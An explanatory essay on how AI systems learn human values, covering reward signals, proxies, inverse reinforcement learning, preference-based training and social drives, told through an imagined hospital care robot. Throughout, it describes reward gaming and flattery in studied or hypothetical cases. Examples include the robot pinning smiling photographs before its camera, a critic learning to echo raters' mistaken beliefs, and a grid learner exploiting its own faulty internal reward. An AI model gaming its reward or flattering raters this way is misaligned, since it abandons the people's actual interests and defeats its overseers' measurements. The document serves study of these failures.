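# Learning Human Values from Interaction, and How Images, Simulations and Other Proxies Can Exploit What Is Learned

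## What does it mean for a machine to learn values, and what is a proxy?

Value learning is any method by which an AI system learns to estimate what people want or care about, instead of having programmers specify it by hand. The system may watch people, take corrections from them, or have social drives that make human contact rewarding. In each case, what it learns usually tracks what people care about but sometimes does not.

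Suppose the makers of a care robot for a hospital ward train it to make patients happy. No instrument measures happiness directly, so they have the robot recognise it by the smiling faces in its camera images. The robot could fetch water, straighten pillows and keep lonely patients company. It could also pin photographs of smiling people in front of the camera, or run a simulated ward whose patients smile all day. All of these count as success by the makers' standard, and the photographs take the least effort.

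The invented robot is based on a real proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2001) suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then fix what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

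### Reinforcement learning in outline

Hibbard's scheme relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the robot acts in response to its situation and then receives a single number, the reward signal. On the ward, the software might return 1 when the camera registers a smile and 0 when it does not. Training uses this signal to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that came before it, which changes the robot's policy, the rule that links situations to actions.

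The latest reward alone is a poor guide, because good actions often pay off late. Helping a patient through painful exercises produces a grimace today and smiles next week. So the robot also learns a prediction of how much reward, added up over the future, it can expect from a given situation or action. (Textbooks call this a value function, a technical use of "value" with nothing moral in it.) After each step, training moves the old prediction a fraction of the way towards what happened:

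new prediction = old prediction + α × (outcome − old prediction)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the outcome is the reward just received plus any further reward the robot now predicts. If the robot had predicted 0.4 for bringing water to a thirsty patient and the outcome was 1, then with α at 0.1 the prediction rises to 0.46. Over thousands of rounds, the policy shifts towards actions with high predictions. The robot also occasionally tries actions at random and finds some that nobody demonstrated, which could include one involving a photograph.

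Some systems, called model-free, learn only which situations have gone along with reward, without representing why. A model-based system also learns to predict what the world will look like after an action, and then scores the predicted result. Herd, Read and colleagues point out in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that model-free learning needs vastly less computation, and people seem to use model-based learning for only some of their decisions. Chatbot developers usually also train a network, called a reward model, on human judgements about which answers are better, and use its output as the reward signal.

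### Wants, reward signal and learned motivation

What people want, the reward signal and the learned motivation can now differ on the ward. People want the patients to be well and content. The reward signal is the number the software produces when the camera registers a smile. The learned motivation is whatever the trained robot pursues once its makers put it to work.

The reward signal departs from what people want as soon as the makers choose something to count. A count of smiles leaves out the patient who is content and asleep, and it includes the patient who smiles politely at a robot that annoys her. Averaging can add another error. Hibbard himself warned that a machine built to maximise average human happiness might have its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died, since the average would go up. Similarly, a robot rewarded for the average happiness of the patients in a ward could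 increase its reward by moving the unhappy ones into the corridor. These errors would remain even if the robot's camera detected every smile correctly.

Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than installing the reward signal inside the robot as a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a system rewarded for picking up trash. The reward strengthens the routines that recognise trash, seek it and put it away, and the system need never come to value the reward itself. On that account, the care robot might leave training with a motivation to see smiles, to have patients close by, or to hear a nurse's approving voice, depending on what happened to accompany reward. Herd and colleagues describe how, in people, anything that predicts a rewarding outcome can become rewarding in itself, which is how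 people learn to pursue money and, in some cases, stamps.

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online series that began in December 2025, gives a more pessimistic account. It analyses a chatbot with a separate component, the critic, that only predicts reward. Training favours whatever predicts reward best, and human raters make predictable mistakes. Suppose the raters try to reward honesty. The critic could learn to score a text higher when it matches the system's own best estimate of the truth, or when it matches what the rater believes. These rules are about equally complicated, and they agree whenever the rater is right. When the rater is wrong, only matching the rater's belief earns the reward, so training favours flattery, and the error in the reward signal becomes part of the system's motivation.

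The essay reasonably treats this analysis with a "grain of salt", because it concerns a simplified design. Current language models have no separate critic, and they are first trained on a large body of human writing, which probably contributes a lot to their mostly decent behaviour.

The essays disagree about how closely the learned motivation matches the reward signal. If some component is trained to predict reward, a close match is plausible. If training only strengthens habits that happened to work, the motivation may be directed at anything that accompanied reward. In neither case do the makers have a reason to assume that the motivation is about patients. Errors in the reward signal and errors in what the robot learns from it also don't always add up. A robot with a crude reward signal could, by luck, come to pursue the patients' comfort, while one with an excellent signal could fixate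 on the nurse's uniform.

The purpose of reward is also unsettled in the study of natural minds. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve.

### Proxies and substitutes

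A proxy is something measurable or recognisable that usually accompanies what people want, and that a designer or a learning system uses in its place. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, exam marks for understanding. A substitute is an image, a simulation or an altered signal that triggers a learned motivation without the thing the motivation was meant to be about. The pinned photograph is one, and so is a camera feed that a bored visitor has tampered with, since an outsider can supply a substitute as easily as the robot can. (Where a system deliberately changes what it perceives or believes so that its goals seem fulfilled, Herd and colleagues speak of representation hacking.)

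Substitutes can exploit learned values because those values are only partly reliable. A learned value is right about the kinds of cases that training contained, and it may be right about a new kind, but its record in training does not settle whether it is.

Counting the possibilities shows why. Each scene on the ward can be described by three yes-or-no facts: whether a smile is in view, whether a living person is in the room, and whether the robot has just helped someone. That makes 8 possible scenes and 2⁸, or 256, ways of sorting them into good and bad. If the robot saw only the 4 scenes with a living person during training, 16 of the 256 sortings fit everything it saw. Half of those 16 label a smile in an empty room as good.

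The gap is enormous for real images. In *Magical Categories*, the AI-safety writer Yudkowsky considers black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. No feasible set of examples can narrow these down to one, so the result also depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to produce some sortings rather than others. That bias may or may not match what the makers had in mind. Because it is strong, the count alone doesn't show that a bad sorting is likely.

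Yudkowsky also retells an old story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly sorted its training photographs and another hundred that the researchers had held back, but in the Pentagon's own trials it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The held-back photographs had the same pattern, so the network's success on them was little evidence that it could recognize tanks. Engineers call a change from the situations in training to different ones a distribution shift.

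Early success can mislead in the same way. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky imagines a system whose makers show it happy, smiling people labelled as high-value events. At first it makes real people smile, and the method seems to work, but once the system has the means, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

Hibbard objected that a machine that intelligent would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a face. Yudkowsky answered that accuracy can be judged only once it is settled what counts as a smile. People exclude the molecular smiley because of what they want the machine to do, and the training pictures don't show that reason. This answer seems right for a system that learns only from labelled pictures. It is weaker for one that has also absorbed a great deal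 of human writing about what smiles are for, though such a system would still need a motivation that draws on that knowledge. Yudkowsky also questioned the choice of proxy, since a sufficiently powerful machine with a perfect concept of the human smile could still wire human faces into smiling.

### Reading a measure and optimising it

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. A nurse who sees more smiles on the ward than last week has learned something. Her looking does not produce the smiles, so they still come from the usual causes, such as less pain or a visit from a grandchild.

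The robot's position is different because it chooses what causes the smiles. Suppose an hour of fetching and carrying yields 8 registered smiles and a lot of comfort, an hour of jokes yields 6 smiles and a little comfort, and an hour in front of a wall of photographs yields 500 smiles and no comfort. The ward's past records contain no walls of photographs, so in those records smiles and comfort rise and fall together. A robot searching for the highest smile count will choose the photographs, the one action for which that correlation fails.

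A proxy can mislead the robot even without outlandish options. Suppose the smile count of each possible action is its real benefit plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then an action that scores 10 points above average brings, on average, only 5 points of real benefit, and the other 5 are error. This matters little to the nurse, since most of what she sees lies near the average. But the robot picks the action with the highest score, which tends to have a large error as well as a large benefit. That action still does some good in this case. Over-optimisation begins when further gains on the proxy lower the true objective, for instance when the photographs start to take time away from the water rounds.

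### Why designers do not simply write the goal down

Since proxies can be unreliable, an obvious alternative is to state the goal directly. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics are the best-known attempt, and they begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He compared the approach to building intelligence from a list of rules, which had not worked, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

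Nobody has a physical description of happiness, satisfaction or preference, as Herd and colleagues observe, and people arguably do not know exactly what they mean by these words. People also care about more than happiness. The philosopher William Frankena listed things worth having for their own sake, including health, knowledge, friendship, justice, adventure and a good reputation. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, argues that no one could encode that list in a page of computer code. It concedes that a definite proof would first need a settled theory of what makes things valuable, so the claim rests on how complex the list looks. That is still fairly persuasive, because most of the items would need their own definition, with its own borderline cases.

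Even a precisely defined goal can lose its meaning for a machine that keeps learning. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of a system built to maximise diamond. Diamond can be defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but a system that later learns about quarks may no longer have anything in its model of the world that clearly corresponds to that definition. The meaning of "make people happy" can shift much more easily. A system could start with ordinary kindness and later conclude that forcibly giving people heroin achieves the goal better. An instruction such as "do what I mean" has the same problem, because the machine has to interpret that too.

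If designers kept the machine from using its own intelligence to interpret its goals, they would have to specify everything themselves. For a goal like human happiness, Herd and colleagues judge this either impossible or so difficult that it would be impractically slow. They do not conclude that learned values are safe, because values that spread by association can also spread to simulations of the thing valued. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) similarly describes learning an approximate reward function as one response to the difficulty of saying precisely which behaviour is desirable, and warns that optimising the approximation can overlook side effects or encourage a system to seek power.

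So the makers of the care robot let it learn from the people on the ward. They still have to decide what it should learn from. It could infer the patients' goals from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, or it could learn from which of two outcomes the patients say they prefer.

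## How can a system infer what people value from what they do and say?

If a patient chose tea over juice three mornings in a row, a nurse would conclude that she likes tea. Inverse reinforcement learning draws this kind of conclusion by calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward signal and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make sense of it. A reward function is a rule that gives every situation or action a number. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for solving this problem.

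If the robot works out what people's movements are for, it can plan a new route when the ward moves the kettle, whereas copying the movements would take it to an empty shelf.

### Working backwards from choices

Suppose first that the patient always does the best thing available to her. Each of her actions then rules out some reward functions, because the action she took must bring at least as much future reward as anything else she could have done. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that the remaining reward functions are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can work out from the environment and her policy.

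Some reward functions that fit the observed behaviour are useless. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer it to another rule.

Real people also choose badly now and then. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed only that a person usually picks better options. In their model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, meaning its reward plus whatever reward follows from it. For a choice between two drinks this becomes the logistic rule:

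P(tea) = e^(α × value of tea) / (e^(α × value of tea) + e^(α × value of juice))

The constant e is about 2.718, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and when α is very high she almost always picks the better one.

Now the robot can treat her choice as evidence. Say it considers two hypotheses equally likely: either tea is worth 2 more to her than juice, or juice is worth 2 more than tea. Take α to be 1. If she prefers tea, the rule gives her a probability of 0.88 of picking it, and if she prefers juice, a probability of 0.12. She picks tea. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives

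P(prefers tea | picked tea) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second cup of tea raises this probability to 0.98, while a glass of juice on the second day would return it to 0.5. With α at 0.5, the first choice would have raised it only to 0.73, because a less reliable chooser's actions are weaker evidence of what they prefer. The calculation also assumes that the robot understands the situation correctly. If the juice was out of reach, the choice of tea mostly reflects where the trolley was rather than what the person prefers.

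Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. Two kinds of simulated agent stood in for people. One had stopped learning a little short of the best policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead. The method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Both agents were nearly rational, so the test was not very demanding.

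### What perfect observation leaves open

Observing more behaviour is not always enough to determine the reward. In a numerical example, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) computes the best policy for a known reward function, then tries to recover the reward from that policy. The recovered reward leads to almost the same behaviour but differs from the original. The calculation uses the complete policy and a complete description of the environment, so lack of data cannot explain the difference.

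*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if a person follows the exponential choice rule with a known α, their policy determines their reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. For example, adding a bonus for entering the garden and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the delay between them, makes no plan better or worse, because the two cancel over time.

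The other kind of change moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. For example, a call button might bring a nurse half the time and a porter the other half. A reward of 2 for the nurse and 0 for the porter averages 1, and so does a reward of 1 for each, so the patient will press the button equally often in both cases. If the hospital then rewires the button so that only porters come, pressing it is worth 0 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. The ambiguity was harmless before the rewiring but causes an error afterwards, which is a simple example of the problem with distribution shift.

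A person who makes occasional mistakes reveals more about the strength of their preferences than one who never does. Someone who always picks tea over juice could like it slightly more or vastly more. With α at 1, someone who picks tea 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than juice, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 units more.

### Making the robot a partner

A robot that infers a person's reward function should not adopt it as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that people's behaviour in the morning shows a desire for coffee, but that the robot should not want coffee itself. They also object to assuming that the person acts alone while the robot watches, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A person teaching the robot well would explain the steps and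 show it where the spare beans are, and the robot would ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the relationship between a human and a robot as a game. At the start, a number or list of numbers, θ, is chosen at random to describe what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. At each step, both players see the situation, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, their actions and θ. Because they share the reward, the robot has to learn what the human wants in order to do well. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to teach, without anyone programming either behaviour.

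"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the robot doesn't know θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

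Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. A robot watched a demonstrator steer across a map, then had to collect reward from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator went directly to the richest spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A demonstrator who chose movements to teach the robot also visited the other rich area. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert. The robot also did best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly reliable but not perfect. The demonstrators were programs with the robot's learning method built into their calculations, which no real nurse would have.

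The best joint plan also assumes that human and robot can agree on their strategies before the game begins, which the researchers call infeasible in practice, and finding it takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduces that computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught and the robot still read her actions as teaching. However, θ is fixed throughout the game, so the model cannot represent a patient who changes her mind.

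A care robot that counts smiles would treat the pinned photograph as a success. Under the cooperative approach, the robot is uncertain what the patient wants and treats a smile only as evidence of it, so a photograph the robot put up itself gives it no information about her. The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off, which the off-switch game examines. All this depends on the robot having a sound model of how people's wants show in their behaviour. If its makers build in the rule that a smile in view means a contented patient, whatever produced the smile, the robot will take the photograph as evidence that she is contented.

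### Asking which of two is better

People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce themselves. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a training method based on such judgements. The method learns from what people say rather than from what they do, such as the patient's choice of tea.

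Their system trains a policy and a reward model together by repeating the following steps, all running at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts the resulting behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person picks one, calls them equal or says that they cannot compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
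3. The reward model adjusts itself to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The step from comparisons to rewards uses the logistic rule again. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in a similar way. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person agreed with the model and 1.31 if not. Because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Under that assumption, a gap of 1 gives a probability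 of 0.71, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

The method needed surprisingly little feedback:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but one game where it never passed the first level |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Consistent backflips, after less than an hour of human time |
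| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | About 1,300 | Worked for much of the time, but changes of background caused confusion |

For the robotics tasks and games, contractors spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours judging less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

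The timing of the feedback mattered. In an experiment where a program replaced the human judges, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes led the system playing Pong to avoid losing points without scoring any, so volleys repeated the same movements endlessly. The reward model had seen only early, clumsy play and captured only part of what counted as good, and the policy then optimised that part. If people judge new clips as the policy improves, they can mark such behaviour down. They cannot correct what the clips fail to show, though, and judges have approved of a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

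The logistic rule also assumes that people make errors in a particular way. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for this kind of learning, warns that this assumption can lead to poor inferences when people err in other ways. If hospital staff tend to favour whichever robot moves more confidently, thousands of extra comparisons will make the reward model more certain of that preference instead of averaging it out.

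### Written principles and AI judges

Chatbot developers now add written principles and judgements by AI systems to this recipe. Anthropic describes its approach in *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026. The constitution sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it at various stages of training, a practice that grew out of Constitutional AI, a method it has used since 2023.

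The constitution influences Claude largely through training data that Claude writes. Anthropic says this data includes material that helps Claude learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings replace the comparisons that contractors made for Christiano and colleagues. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a reward model could learn from them just as it learns from a person's choices between video clips.

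*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with some hard constraints left in place, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. This partly answers Hibbard's worry about laws and loopholes, since a model given the reason for a rule can use that reason in cases the rule's writers did not foresee. It also makes the model's behavior depend more on how it interprets the text.

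Judgements by an AI system are probably cheap enough to cover far more situations than contractors could. A published text also lets outsiders check behaviour against it, which Anthropic gives as a reason for publishing. But the judge may share the faults of the model it is judging. Anthropic can use the material to train future versions of Claude, so one version's misreading of a principle could pass to the next, and a judge with the same misreading would not catch it. Human comparisons provide separate information, though they have errors of their own. A company's description of its training is also good evidence of what the company does, but weaker evidence that the result works.

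### The patient who always picks what she hates

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

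A patient who likes tea and always chooses what she likes best will drink tea every morning. So will a perfectly perverse patient who hates tea and always chooses what she likes least. In the worked example, the perverse patient's values and α both have the opposite sign, and because the rule multiplies them, the signs cancel. Each choice is therefore as probable for one patient as for the other. A robot that initially assigned the two possibilities equal probability would still do so however many choices it observed.

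This holds for any person and any set of values. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

A planner could also ignore values and produce the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given, so every reward function is compatible with everything a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the robot then does, its result under some reward function falls short of the best possible by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

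A preference for simple explanations would not let a robot rule out the perverse patient. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values together. Turning an ordinary patient into a perverse one takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to that length. Some hypotheses are simpler still, for example that the patient values nothing and merely behaves as she does. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true description is the shortest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

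They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description of a person is much longer than the useless ones, because it has to record which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind about what was rational after hearing an argument. The exact part of the result, about the minus sign, is hard to dispute. The claim about length is plausible, but much of its support comes from past failures to find a short description.

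### Ruling her out

Nobody meets patients who always act against their own preferences, and the single assumption that people get what they want more often than chance would allow is enough to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as acting well, and argue that behaviour alone cannot supply them, so someone has to add them.

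The harder cases lie between the rational patient and the perverse one. One such patient sincerely wants to stop smoking but goes outside for a cigarette on five evenings out of seven. With a gap of 2 and α at 1, each cigarette multiplies the odds that she prefers to smoke by about 7.4, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. After a week the odds are about 400 to 1, so the robot brings her a lighter. The inference is wrong because the logistic rule allows for random slips, but hers are all toward smoking.

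Some researchers model specific human biases instead of random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning or overvaluing what is close at hand. Such a model could explain the cigarettes as impatience, but it helps only with the biases its designers included. Armstrong and Mindermann also report a more flexible attempt, in which the learned planner starts as the usual noisy chooser and then adapts to a systematically irrational one.

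Combining several kinds of evidence would also help with the smoker, who says on Monday that she wants to quit. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) combines demonstrations and human feedback in a single calculation. When people's words and actions conflict, a robot at least has a sign that something is biased. But speech is behaviour too, and a perverse patient would say the opposite of what she means. So words add information only if we assume that people are mostly sincere, or at least that their words mislead in different ways from their actions.

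Practical methods for choosing among reward functions make similar assumptions. The 2024 framework discards useless candidates by favouring rewards under which the expert does much better than someone acting at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from several imperfect people, compares them with a policy that its designers know or assume to be substantially worse. Both comparisons rule out the perverse patient because they fix in advance which behaviour is bad. These assumptions are modest and reasonable, but they settle only the easy cases, since knowing that someone does better than random doesn't tell us whether the fifth cigarette was a mistake.

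A system could instead begin with a good idea of what people are like. Ramachandran and Amir built such knowledge into a model of adventure games by assuming that similar situations probably have similar rewards. Language models get far more of this knowledge from human writing. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. That text contains many judgements that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. People write that they regret smoking a cigarette or that a friend drinks because he is lonely, and they explain why they would not count a photograph as company.

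This seems the most promising of the replies. It largely resolves the case of the perverse patient, because very little human writing would make sense if people sought what they hate. It helps less with contested cases, because people disagree about those in their writing too. The theorem still applies, since treating what people write about themselves as roughly true is itself an assumption, though a mild one.

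People face the same problem, because nobody can observe another person's values directly. Yet they judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation.

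## Could a system acquire values through social drives, as children do?

If people share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation, evolution probably supplied some of them. It also gave people drives, which are built-in sources of reward such as eating when hungry. Many drives concern other people. Small children, for example, enjoy company and praise without anyone teaching them to. One proposal for AI is to build a system that imitates the essential computations of human thought, give it similar basic drives that make contact with people rewarding, and let it acquire its values from the people it deals with.

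A care robot built this way would seek out patients, and their reactions would matter to it, before it knew what any of them wanted. Supporters of the proposal suspect that such drives may also be essential for mental development, in which case developers could not leave them out to save time. They add that it makes sense to predict such a machine's behaviour from human behaviour, which would be a mistake with other designs.

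Jilk, in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, doubts that any formula for reward could capture human interests. He wants artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) to be "educated and reared much like a human child", in caring surroundings. He admits his views are well outside the mainstream. Nobody has built such a machine, so the evidence comes from small simulations and from theories about people.

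### When the caregiver leaves

An ordinary reinforcement learner drops a behaviour once nothing rewards it, so it would lose behaviour that depends on people's rewards when those people leave. Most children, by contrast, keep their manners after they leave home.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, reproduced this problem with a simulated learner on a five-by-five grid containing three obstacles. The learner could turn or move forward, and each forward move carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, so a trip to a square four moves away earned a net 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The same trip then earned −0.18, while turning on the spot carried no penalty. Staying put had become the better policy, and the learner's performance quickly fell to zero.

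Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added a second network, which they call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict what reward the caregiver will give for each action in each situation. When the caregiver leaves, its prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

reward = cost of moving + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The network closely resembles the reward models that developers use for chatbots, except that it learns from numbers instead of comparisons. With this network, the learner kept reaching the green square after its caregiver left, as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

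The internal reward also let the learner keep learning without the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with one block in the grid, removed the caregiver, and gave it another 6,000 episodes with five blocks and only its internal reward. It did significantly better than a copy that stopped learning when the caregiver left. It did nearly as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's real rewards. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten runs of each, the test could have missed a modest difference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest the internal reward helped because judging one step is easier than planning a whole route, so a learner that still recognises success in a harder grid can work out by trial and error how to get there.

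In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a different player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the learner could move it. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. The learner with the internal model kept moving the boulder in grids it had not seen, while the learner without the model stopped helping.

The internal model has to be accurate, however. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of green squares it reached fell. The learner had found loops to which the faulty model gave high rewards. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1 for each turn on the spot. Twenty turns then bring a reward of 2, more than the learner gets for reaching three green squares. This is reward hacking of the learner's own internal signal, and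 the caregiver is no longer there to notice it.

More feedback helps a lot in this setting, since each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use this to say when a learner is ready to be on its own. If n is the amount of feedback so far, B(n) the benefit of the internal model it produces and C(n) what the feedback costs, the caregiver can leave once

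∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

that is, once one more reward would cost more than it improves. The learner itself can barely estimate B, because B depends on a future it has not seen. In people, cultural evolution may have settled roughly how long childhood should last. The makers of a robot would have to guess.

The experiments show that the mechanism works when the caregiver rewards exactly what she wants and the goal is a coloured square. Real praise is harder to interpret. A caregiver would more naturally reward the helper when it moved the boulder, because its part of the task is then done. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expect that their learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. Similarly, a nurse who thanks a robot for pulling a chair out of a patient's way could teach it to move furniture for its own sake.

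### Sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the organisation Astera, has tried to work out which drives make people kind. He sketched a brain circuit for them in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and described their effects on everyday life in *Social drives 1* (2025). He treats reward as a signal in the brain, so eating cheese causes a reward, but the cheese itself is not one. In his account, a desire is a learned idea that seems good because it was active just before a reward, and it lasts only as long as the reward function keeps reinforcing it. The grid learner without an internal model stopped seeking green squares for the same reason.

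The proposed circuit responds to what another person seems to feel. Its effect depends on whether the brain currently classes that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the person is thinking about me:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about me |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
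| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

The brain still needs some way of knowing what the other person feels. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests a mechanism based on overlap between ideas. Over a lifetime, part of a person's brain learns to predict when he is about to cringe, for instance when somebody punches him in the stomach. The idea of somebody else being punched in the stomach shares some brain activity with the idea of being punched there himself, so watching it happen produces a faint cringe signal. Inborn circuits can use this signal as information about the other person. The reaction need not be kind, since the same faint signal can cause pleasure when the person in pain is a rival.

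For a machine, Byrnes would fix the setting permanently at "friend", which would remove the bottom row of the table. He notes that a system lacking a major human emotion might be worse at recognizing that emotion in people.

The account explains a lot with one circuit, which is also a reason for caution. As far as Byrnes knows, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy. When a reader of *Social drives 1* proposed testing the theory by recording people's facial muscles, Byrnes answered that almost any result would be easy to explain afterwards. He acknowledges the danger of making up stories to fit the facts, but the theory doesn't yet have much experimental support.

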